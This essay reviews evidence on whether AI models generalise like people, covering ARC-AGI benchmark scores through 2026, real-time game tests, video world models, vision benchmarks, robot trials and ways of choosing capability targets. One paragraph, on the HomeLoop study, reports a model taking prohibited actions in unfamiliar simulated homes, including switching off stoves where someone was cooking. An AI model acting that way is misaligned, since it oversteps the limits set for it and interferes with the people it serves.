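ARC Prize (2024) ran a million-dollar contest to find out whether general AI needs new ideas. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, largely thanks to *test-time training*, in which a program briefly retrains a model on the examples in each puzzle. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computation. OpenAI had trained o3 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize considers this a new paradigm. Under the wide version, it is scaling, because it uses more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The two sides could therefore accept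 the same result and still disagree about whether it required a new idea.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of thirty seconds. The released version of o3 scored about 3%. That year's contest winner reached 24%, but in 2026 the winning score was 91.25% and four teams passed 85%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

High scores on these puzzles are hard to interpret. Models receive the puzzles as tables of numbers, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. Gemini 3 Deep Think used this colour code in its reasoning during a test, although the foundation's instructions hadn't mentioned it, so its training data presumably included many such puzzles. Developers can also generate millions of new puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the reasoning behind solutions that pass an automatic check. Little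 in the test is really new to a model trained this way.

Small models can also solve some of the puzzles. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC, a small network that trains from scratch on each puzzle, scored between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026 a model with only 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. These programs can't do anything else, but they show that a well-chosen method can sometimes replace a huge amount of pretraining. This supports the search for better learning algorithms, though it doesn't show that scaling will fail without them.

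### Games without instructions

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or what counts as winning. People and models are told only that this is a game, that they should win it and which controls are available.

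The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, so players don't get the help that ladders and spikes gave Dubey's players. They can still use basic assumptions about objects, shapes, gravity and things that pursue goals. To keep the games different from one another, the designers checked whether one program, at most half as long as two separate solutions, could solve two of them. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

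The foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to try candidate games in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and the designers kept a game only if at least two people finished every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the result as 100% solvable by people. This is true in that every game was solved by someone, but a typical person can't solve them all. For the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, its table lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. Everyone who tried one of these games finished it, while only two of the fourteen people who tried another did.

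A model's score depends on how many moves it makes. For each level, the baseline h is the number of moves that the median player needed, counting only players who finished. If the model needs a moves, its score for the level is

score = (h ÷ a)²

Suppose the baseline is 20 moves. A model that takes 40 moves scores (20 ÷ 40)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. The run ends at 100 moves, five times the baseline. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last counts five times as much as the first. A model that matches the baseline on the first four levels but fails the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or 67%. Beating the baseline on a level earns a small bonus, which can make up for a slow level but can't raise the score for the whole game above 100%.

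The foundation first used the second-best player as the baseline, then switched to the median because one lucky early choice could decide who came second. The switch raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

A model with a very low score can't have finished most of the games, even by playing slowly. Squaring punishes slow play heavily, but the limit on moves means that every finished level earns at least 4%. A model with a total score of 0.5% therefore can't have finished more than about an eighth of the levels, weighted by importance.

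### From under 1% to 100%

When the test came out, the best score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT 5.4 scored 0.2% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.1%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* still described as scandalously low for a model that could refute mathematical conjectures.

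OpenAI blamed part of this on how the foundation ran the test. The standard setup discards a model's hidden reasoning after every move and carries over only the text of its reply, so the model has to keep writing notes to itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when the company let it keep its reasoning and had the system condense long sessions. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the standard setup.

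The foundation now reports both kinds of result. It calls the second setup a provider adapter because that setup uses memory features from the model's developer.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79%, later 81.2% | – |
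| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, come from different setups, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Sol's 7.8% should instead be compared with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for about two months. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its best result in the standard setup.

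Software built around a model can make the test too easy. A research team at Duke University built a program around Opus 4.6 that raised its score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model still scored 0% on another game with the same program. The program had evidently supplied ideas that suited some games and not others. The adapter supplies only a working memory, with no ideas about games. People don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the adapter seems the better setup for comparing a model with a person. The standard setup is better for comparing models with one another because it treats them all alike, and the foundation still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it.

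### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, running with the adapter at maximum effort, finished the games and used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, averaging 51.7% fewer per level. The baseline excludes everyone who failed the level, so most of the people tested did worse than it.

The designers had predicted that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, because a model that solved a game would still need much more exploration than a person. But they now say that leading models show an almost binary pattern, in which a model that has understood how a game works plays about as efficiently as people do.

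In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording where things were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. In another setup, where it could also run code, it wrote tools for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. This looks like the world models that Lake and colleagues thought people were building in Frostbite.

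By the end of 2026, models from two companies could explore an unfamiliar environment, work out its goal and act efficiently. They could do this almost perfectly with the adapter, and Anthropic's best model could do most of it without one. So one of the strongest claims behind premise 4, that models trained with existing methods couldn't do this, was wrong, though it was reasonable in 2025. How much of human generalisation these abilities cover depends on what the games don't test.

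### What the games leave out

In these games, nothing on the screen changes until the player moves, and only moves count towards the score, so a model can consider thousands of possible moves before making one. The test therefore measures how much experience a player needs, but not whether the player can think fast enough to keep up with events, which real-time games test more directly.

The rules are also fixed, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Every game has a definite goal, and no other player has plans of their own. A new employee has to deal with colleagues who misremember things and with goals that nobody has stated clearly. The foundation accepts that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

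Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. Participants received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. If they had succeeded as often on these games as on the public ones, they would have received about $35 per finished game, a tenth of Astra's cost per game. Price matters to anyone who wants to use such a model, but it isn't part of learning efficiency, and it may fall. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an openly available model on a single graphics card for nine hours. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's contest. It had no training on the test games and learned each one only by testing guesses about the rules and keeping files of what it had confirmed or ruled out.

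A more serious doubt concerns the models' prior training. If OpenAI had trained Astra on a million similar games, Astra might need very few moves in a new one and still be an inefficient learner by Chollet's definition, which also takes prior knowledge into account. The foundation warned about this kind of training when it released the test, and OpenAI hasn't published a full account of Astra's training data.

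Such training may not explain everything. The hidden games differ by design from the public ones, and Astra improved at the same time in mathematics, programming and computer use, where practice on grid games would help very little. The human players also had relevant experience, since most adults have played plenty of games. But nobody has measured Astra's or the players' prior knowledge, so the result shows only that Astra needs less new experience than people do in these games, not that it is the more efficient learner in Chollet's full sense.

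### Whether a solver can reuse the rule

A person who has worked out a puzzle's rule can normally do more with it than solve the next puzzle. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether AI models can too in *PotARCin*. They gave five models the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and asked them to use each rule in five further ways: write a program that carries it out, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

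The models gave the right answer to between 63% and 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. Part of this drop is expected, because a model that passes each of five unrelated tests 80% of the time will pass all five only 33% of the time. The inconsistency within a model's own answers is more revealing. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but got one of three other tests wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only about a fifth of the time, so in most of these cases it failed to follow a rule it had stated correctly.

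On 50 new puzzles, the models solved between 17% and 64% in the ordinary way but passed all five tests on only 1% to 8%. These puzzles were somewhat harder, so unfamiliarity isn't the only possible cause. The study's only human comparison was members of the research team checking that the new puzzles had findable solutions, so we don't know how often ordinary people would pass all five tests.

The study's models included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which had scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort. When Beger and colleagues gave Claude no reasoning budget, the share of puzzles on which it passed all five tests fell from 37.6% to 21.8%, so more reasoning might have raised the other scores. The findings are good evidence that a model can score high on ARC-AGI-1 with a weak grasp of the rules, but they provide little evidence about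 Astra.

Finding out whether Astra's understanding is more flexible would require a similar test on the games. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that solving a task in few moves doesn't show what a system has learned or whether it revised its beliefs for good reasons. They suggest altering the task and watching how behaviour changes. A player who has understood the game should carry on as before if only the colours change, but if a rule changes, the player should revise the beliefs that depend on it and keep the rest.

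### Which version of scaling succeeded

The narrow version still fails, because years of larger pretraining runs barely improved scores on ARC-AGI-1. Large gains came only after developers added long reasoning and the reinforcement learning that makes it useful. But pretraining still contributes a great deal. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs, which won an interim prize for open-source ARC-AGI-3 systems in June, attributed its gains to better base models and the use of images. Tufa Labs also found that its hand-designed tools made the model play worse, much as Sutton would have predicted.

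It is harder to be certain about the wide version, because OpenAI hasn't fully explained how it built Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Those are the familiar stages of training, but a big bet could include a new algorithm. Competitors followed quickly, which makes a single secret discovery less likely. Within about three months, Google had a model that scored 97.5% with an adapter, and Anthropic had one that beat both of OpenAI's Astra models in the standard setup. Several companies could have found the same new algorithm at about the same time, but a simpler explanation is that they were all scaling up similar methods. Preserving a model's reasoning between moves isn't a new learning algorithm, since it only stops the system from discarding what the model has worked out.

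Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of scaling, interprets the result differently. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he calls Astra's notes vindication. Astra's success does seem to involve something like the symbolic models he recommended. But if Astra learned to make them through ordinary training, developers didn't need to build them in, which supports Sutton's advice about method. Marcus also asks how robust the ability is and expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

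Early evidence from ordinary work supports his caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Models can fail for many reasons besides slow learning, so this result doesn't restore the wide version of premise 4. But it does show that success at unfamiliar games hasn't yet carried over to all cognitive work.

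For unfamiliar turn-based games, premise 4 is, on current evidence, probably true of the narrow version and probably false of the wide one. Defenders of the premise can still argue that the wide version will fail where the situation changes while the system is choosing its next move, or where learning has to build up over months.

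## Perception in real time and in the physical world

The games in ARC-AGI-3 change only when the player acts, and they consist of clean coloured cells, with nothing that can slip, spill or break. Washing up in a shared kitchen is harder because other people keep moving, one object hides another, and the hand has to grip a wet glass with the right force. If scaled-up models still lack something that people have, it may well show up in tasks like this.

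### How far a scene moves while a model thinks

An agent that looks, thinks and then acts is always acting on an old picture. *Latency* is the delay between the look and the act. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, timed people and AI agents in fast-moving video games. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. An object moving at speed v covers a distance of v × t in t seconds, so at those rates a street scene would change by this much between one action and the next:

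| Time between actions | Pedestrian (1.4 m/s) | Car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 s (people) | 1.2 m | 12 m |
| 2.9 s (quickest agent) | 4.1 m | 40 m |
| 11.1 s (slowest agent) | 16 m | 154 m |

A car moving steadily needn't cause much trouble, because an agent that knows its speed can plan for where it will be. Unforeseen changes are harder to handle. If the car starts to accelerate at a constant rate *a* just after the agent has looked, its predicted position will be wrong by ½*at*² after *t* seconds. At 1 m/s², the error is 0.4 metres after 0.87 seconds and 4.2 metres after 2.9 seconds. Doubling the delay quadruples the error, so a slower agent needs a better world model to do as well as a faster one.

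Engineers can hide some of the delay. Many robot models predict a short run of movements, called an action chunk, all at once, and the robot can carry out one chunk while the model computes the next. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, published a method of this kind in June 2025. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* describes a system that runs quick and extended reasoning in parallel. The system does better than either kind of reasoning alone as tasks get harder and time gets shorter.

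### A hundred popular games

Stopping the world while the model thinks removes latency, so any remaining failures must have another cause. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI GAMESTORE* with 100 games adapted from the top charts of Apple's App Store and Steam, a shop for computer games. A language model rewrote each one as a short browser game, and the researchers played it and requested repairs until it worked. They then recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for 120 seconds each in a single session.

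They also tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For the models, the game paused after every second of play. Each model then received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, and chose which keys to press in each fifth of the next second. After 120 turns, it had played for two minutes, as long as a person did.

Ying and colleagues scored each model on each game as a percentage of the median person's score, with a minimum of 1%. They combined the 100 game scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the hundredth root, so that a few enormous scores don't outweigh many failures. The best model reached 8.5%, or 8.26% according to an appendix. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people, though the paper also gives a figure of 15 to 20 times.

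The average doesn't show how unevenly the models performed across games. They scored under 1% of the human median on 30 to 40% of the games and made moderate progress on most of the others. For example, a model that got the minimum score of 1 on 35 games and 27 on each of the other 65 would have a geometric mean of 27^0.65, or about 8.5.

To find out what made games difficult, three of the researchers rated each one from 0 to 5 on seven mental demands. Grouping the games by their highest-rated demand gives these results:

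| Main demand | Games | Models' average score (% of human median) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing and matching objects | 17 | 15.5 |
| Timing and coordination | 38 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| Several equally | 29 | 4.7 |
| Working out hidden rules | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Reasoning about other characters | 1 | 3.4 |

Several rows contain very few games. But when Ying and colleagues counted every game that made a given demand, even as a secondary one, the models again did worst on memory, planning and working out hidden rules. GPT-5.2's mistakes fit this pattern. In a puzzle about pouring coloured liquid between tubes, it kept trying a pour that the rules forbid, whereas people made this mistake early on and then stopped. In a game based on Angry Birds, it often fired horizontally, as if there were no gravity, or away from the targets.

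The set-up may have handicapped the models, which had to commit to a full second of play without seeing the effects of their actions. Ying and colleagues checked this by looking only at games where timing matters little, such as puzzles. The models scored between 5.9% and 8.2% on these games, about the same as before, so slow reactions can't explain most of the gap.

The software around the model is a better candidate. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, scored 12.5% on the ten public games, compared with 5.9% for Opus 4.5 in the standard set-up. Both the model and the software changed, and ten games is a small sample, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

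All seven models date from 2025, so the 8.5% probably doesn't reflect what the best models can do now. Newer models do far better at ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra has also finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, without help. Astra took 24 hours and the run cost $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Most people need three or four hours. Portal came out in 2007 and there are many guides to it online, so this result is better evidence that Astra can navigate a three-dimensional scene than that it can learn an unfamiliar game.

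### Newer models against the clock

Realtime-Bench, which came out in October 2026, tests newer models in environments that keep running while the models decide what to do. It has 20 games, such as Snake, and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before the bidding closes. Tang and colleagues tested 12 models, which received one screenshot a second with labels on everything they could click. They also recruited 27 people and had five of them try each task.

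People succeeded in 72.0% of their attempts at the games, while the best agent succeeded in 31.7%. On the web tasks, Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people only 7.3%, partly because people needed longer to read and understand the rules. Over all 50 tasks, people succeeded about 33% of the time and Astra about 44%. Real-time tasks therefore favour people when they require quick reactions, but can favour models when they require a lot of reading.

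Tang and colleagues then ran six of the models under three different clocks. The ordinary clock keeps running while the model thinks, and the paused clock stops. The third clock advances by n ÷ 64 seconds when a model writes n tokens before acting, so 640 tokens take ten seconds on any hardware.

| Success at high reasoning effort | Paused clock | 64 tokens per second | Ordinary clock |
|---|---|---|---|
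| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Opus 5 fails 86% of its attempts under the ordinary clock and 30% when the clock is paused, so pausing removes about two-thirds of its failures. Slow hardware isn't the whole problem. Opus 5 also thinks for too long, and it still loses 40 percentage points when each token counts for a standard amount of time. More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused, but under the ordinary clock it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16% to 8%. In a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini mentioned the limit in its reasoning, then went over the same coordinates again until 12.5 seconds had passed.

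A faster model can be less reliable. Jev 1.13, designed for quick decisions, answers in under a second, but it succeeded on all three attempts at only 8% of tasks, compared with 36% for Astra. People can adjust how long they think, deciding quickly when a ball is coming at them and slowly when choosing a house. Developers might be able to train models to do the same by penalising them for the time they take during reinforcement learning, which would count as scaling in the wide sense.

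### Learning from video

Text contains little about how fast a ball rolls or how a towel folds, so many researchers want models to learn such things from video. The obvious method is to show a network part of a video and have it predict the missing pixels. Training minimises the squared difference ‖x̂ − x‖² between the predicted pixels x̂ and the real pixels x.

Predicting video frames by minimising average error gives blurry results when the future is uncertain. Suppose a ball hits a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. The prediction with the smallest average error is halfway between the two pictures, with a faint ball on each side, which never happens. Newer video generators avoid the blur by producing a sharp picture of one possible future. But they still have to generate the position of every leaf and ripple, which takes a lot of computing and rarely matters to someone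 trying to catch the ball.

The alternative is to predict an abstract summary. An encoder E turns each stretch of video into a list of numbers, and a predictor P estimates the numbers for the hidden part from those for the visible part. Training minimises |P(E(visible)) − E(hidden)|. The encoder can leave out the leaves, because keeping details that the predictor could never get right would not reduce the error. But the encoder could also bring the error to zero by giving every video the same numbers. Meta's V-JEPA models avoid this by computing the target numbers with a second copy of the encoder, which changes only slowly and which training does not adjust directly.

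In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues compared the two approaches using pairs of possible and impossible events, much like those psychologists show to infants. V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible event in 98% of the pairs in one standard test, while a network that predicted pixels scored close to chance. Even a V-JEPA model trained on only a week of varied video did better than chance. This makes the failure of networks trained on one child's recordings less decisive, since they may have lacked variety. But V-JEPA's ability was fragile. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), Florian Bordes and colleagues used more complicated scenes, and most models fell to about 50%, the level of chance, while people were almost always right.

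A world model becomes useful for control once it can also predict what an action would change. After V-JEPA 2 had learned from a million hours of video, Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. To plan, the system takes a picture of the goal, predicts the outcomes of many possible movements, and chooses the movement whose outcome is closest to the goal when both are represented as numbers by the encoder. It had no training data from the two laboratories where the team tested it. In ten tries per object in each laboratory, it moved a cup to the right place 80% of the time and a box 65% of the time. Planning one movement took 16 seconds. Another world model, which generated video, took about four minutes per movement and failed at both tasks.

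Models that predict pictures have also had successes. Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained an agent entirely inside a simulation of Minecraft learned from recordings of people playing. In the real game, the agent found diamonds, which takes around 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses generated pictures to guide a robot. An instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify where the arm should grip the handle, so a separate world model generates a picture of what the robot's cameras should see shortly afterwards, and the robot model produces movements to match it. Abstract prediction is faster, and probably better for learning physics, but predicting pictures is also a workable way to plan.

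### Tests of seeing

A model has to see a scene correctly before it can predict it. *BabyVision* (January 2026) tests this with 388 questions that need almost no language, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the shape that differs from the rest. Adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at the time, scored 49.7% and did worse than six-year-olds. The researchers suspect that models turn too much of what they see into words, which can describe a red car but not the exact course of a line.

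ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* tests the ability to tell the time on analogue clocks. People get 90.7% right, while the best model listed, Qwen3-VL, gets 39.4%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both score below 33%.

These gaps were large, but the models in both tests are about a year old or older, and their successors' vision may have improved since. The tests still show that models could do well at university-level questions while making visual mistakes that a schoolchild would not.

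### Robots in unfamiliar places

Robots have to see, predict and act at the same time. Their ability to generalise has also been tested less. Physical Intelligence points out that even impressive demonstrations usually took place in a single setting, often with training data from the same room.

In September 2026, the company Figure sent humanoid robots into 30 homes that its Helix 2.5 model had never encountered. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials. A version of the model that had not learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9%. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (智东西, 2026) explains that both versions had the same architecture,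 training method and task-specific data. The robots were also slow, and one took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

The jump from 9% to 56% suggests that Moravec's paradox is at least partly due to missing data, since the learning method stayed the same. However, a person would hardly ever fail to fold towels in a stranger's house, so the remaining gap is large.

Robots can also do some things that their training did not directly cover. Ai and colleagues report that a robot with no laundry in its training data folded a T-shirt about as well as expert human operators did when they first controlled the same robot remotely. Their model could also load a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person talked it through the steps. In *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, Li (2026) describes a model from the company Generalist that learns in context, trying a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12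 seconds with no change to its weights. After learning to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, it also did so with a banana. When researchers gave it a dustpan instead, it pushed the blocks on with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Generalist compares the demonstration to a reminder of something the model can almost do already, so its speed depends on extensive earlier practice, as it did for the people who played Dubey's game.

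Smaller trials show how uneven these abilities are. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports 30 trials on a two-armed robot that the model had never controlled. Before training in simulation, the model failed every time. Afterwards it succeeded in 18 trials, or 60%, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. It failed every trial with two of the objects, knocking over an air pump both times and never picking up a brush.

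Simulations allow many more trials. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), language models control a simulated robot after seeing a demonstration. In eight of the tasks, every test used different objects from the demonstration, and the robot succeeded in 75% to 100% of tests. New combinations of skills are harder. *OpenRUA* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own control programs and has no learned movement skills. The agent completed 28.1% of the combined household tasks that were missing from the benchmark's training data and 26.3% of those that were included, so it did no worse on unfamiliar combinations but failed most tasks of both kinds. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports 71.3% success on unseen combinations from the same benchmark for an agent that directs a pretrained robot model, compared with 40.1% for the best alternative tested. Learned motor skills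 seem to help a good deal, provided another part of the system can rearrange them for a new task.

Changing the house can affect performance as much as changing the task. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Gemma 4, an open model from Google, on 174 combinations of tasks and homes in ten simulated homes. Gemma completed 73 (42.0%), compared with the 105 (60.3%) expected if it had done each task as well as in the main test house. It also took prohibited actions 15 times in the other homes, but never in the main house. It switched off the stove in seven of the eight homes where someone was cooking.

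### Separating speed, perception and learning

Speed is the easiest of the three to isolate, and it explains much of the difference in fast games. Tang and colleagues had an AI judge pick one main cause for each of 2,326 failed attempts. The agent had thought for too long in 19% of them, acted or waited at the wrong moment in 13%, and missed a change on the screen in only 9%. The categories overlap and the judge could be wrong, but these figures agree with the paused-clock results. Slow model responses also account for much of robots' slowness. In the simulated tests with demonstrations, an attempt took a median of 6.4 minutes with GPT-6.1 Sol, and across the models about 80% of the time was spent waiting for the language model to answer. Instant answers would have cut those 6.4 minutes to a little over one.

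Perception is harder to separate from other abilities. A robot that knocks over an air pump may have misjudged where the pump was, or it may have seen the pump correctly and moved badly. The tests that isolate vision were also run on the oldest models. The models tested in AI GameStore did better at games that mainly involved seeing than at any other kind, so vision was probably not their main limitation in games at the end of 2025, even though it was well below human level.

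Some failures clearly come from not yet having learned the task, because practice removes them. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) measured simulated robots' success on hidden layouts before and after the system improved its own control programs. Success rose from 0% to 86.4% at stacking bowls and from 9.1% to 81.8% at fastening screws. But this kind of practice didn't help with every task. Success stayed at 28.9% for making toast and at 0% for storing a laptop and headphones.

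Leading models have become much better at learning from experience when the environment waits for them to act. Epoch AI has agents play the opening of a board game's campaign ten times in a row and lets them keep notes. Early models barely improved from one attempt to the next, but since GPT-6 Astra the best have performed above the median person. It is less clear whether models can learn and react at the same time. ARC-AGI-3's games are unfamiliar but wait for each move, while Realtime-Bench runs in real time but includes familiar games such as Snake and Tetris. Running ARC-AGI-3's games in real time, with their rules still unexplained, would come closer to what the two Frostbite players did in their twenty minutes.

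## How to choose which capabilities to aim for

Robots still fail to fold towels in strangers' houses, and agents take too long to think in games that continue while they do. No research team can work on every gap between AI and people, and closing some would help far more than closing others. According to the four-premise argument, designers should choose which gaps to close by studying human abilities and their evolutionary causes. Researchers have also chosen targets by looking for tasks that AI fails, by sampling paid work, and by working out what a machine would have to do. These methods all produce usable lists, but each has a typical error.

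### Listing human faculties

For more than a century, psychologists have given people mental tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, which suggests that both tests measure the same ability. Factor analysis, the statistical method for finding groups of related tests, led to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with general intelligence at the top, sixteen broad abilities below it and over eighty narrow ones at the bottom.

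In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used this theory to create a score for AGI. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they measure it across ten domains worth ten points each.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
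| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Adding up the points lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power, and warn that a system with 90 points but no long-term memory would be badly impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore combines the domain scores using a range of averages, including ones that penalise imbalance, which lowers GPT-5's score to about 24%. A geometric mean would give GPT-5 zero, because one of its ten domain scores is zero.

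The typical mistake with this method is treating psychologists' categories and weights as a measure of importance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed the theory independently of AI, but that adapting the tests to machines, weighting them and deciding what counts as a pass were later choices. The theory's long record doesn't support any particular set of weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also left out six physical or sensory abilities in the theory, such as smell, touch and control of movement.

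*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, profiles a system's abilities instead of giving it a total score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others. An evaluator would test a system on each faculty with private tasks, then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The profile would show, for each faculty, the percentage of those adults the system outperforms.

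The paper contains only hypothetical profiles, because good tests are scarce for several faculties, including learning. Its list also differs from the earlier one, so psychology evidently leaves a good deal of room for choice. Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. They also have categories for attention, metacognition and social cognition, which are not separate domains in the earlier list.

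### Asking what an ability was for

The evolutionary method is to take an ability, ask what problem it solved for the animal, and compare species that faced this problem with species that didn't. *Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics* (Sloman, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) compares animals that are competent almost from birth with animals that are born helpless. A chick pecks for food soon after hatching, and a young deer can run with the herd within hours. Crows and people take much longer to become competent, but their skills are more flexible and they can solve problems none of their ancestors met. Sloman and colleagues suggest that such species inherit ways of acquiring skills, and that the particular skills depend on what each animal encounters.

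If this is right, the designer of a machine for one fixed job could build its competence in, like a deer's. A machine that has to work in many different places would need something more like a crow's long period of learning.

George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, apply a stricter version of the method to the brain. They doubt that the circuits a frog uses to catch flies can teach us much about general intelligence, because evolution fitted them so closely to one niche. They prefer to study the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain. They consider a feature promising if it occurs in the brain, matches some regularity in the world, and makes learning more efficient when implemented as a program.

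For example, some columns of cells in the visual cortex respond mainly to surfaces, while their neighbours respond mainly to outlines. Shape and surface vary independently in the world; a cup, for instance, can be red or blue. Representing them separately also saves a lot of learning. With 100 shapes and 50 surfaces, it means learning 150 things instead of 5,000 combinations. George and colleagues built this separation into a vision program.

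The typical error in choosing target capabilities is to mistake a limitation of animals for a solution to a problem. George and colleagues warn that some findings about the brain may reflect its material or arbitrary limits on its size. For instance, neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, so brains must do a great deal in parallel whether or not intelligence requires it.

### Looking for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI

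A third approach is to give the same tasks to untrained people and current models, and work on whatever only the people can do. ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known product of this approach. Moravec's paradox, noted decades earlier, is that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for machines. The method needs no theory of intelligence, and it is good at correcting the impression that a model that passes law exams can do anything.

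However, we can't tell from a gap alone whether a model lacks an ability or lacks data, time or somewhere to keep notes. Some gaps also hardly matter. For example, most employers would still accept an otherwise excellent system that misread analogue clocks.

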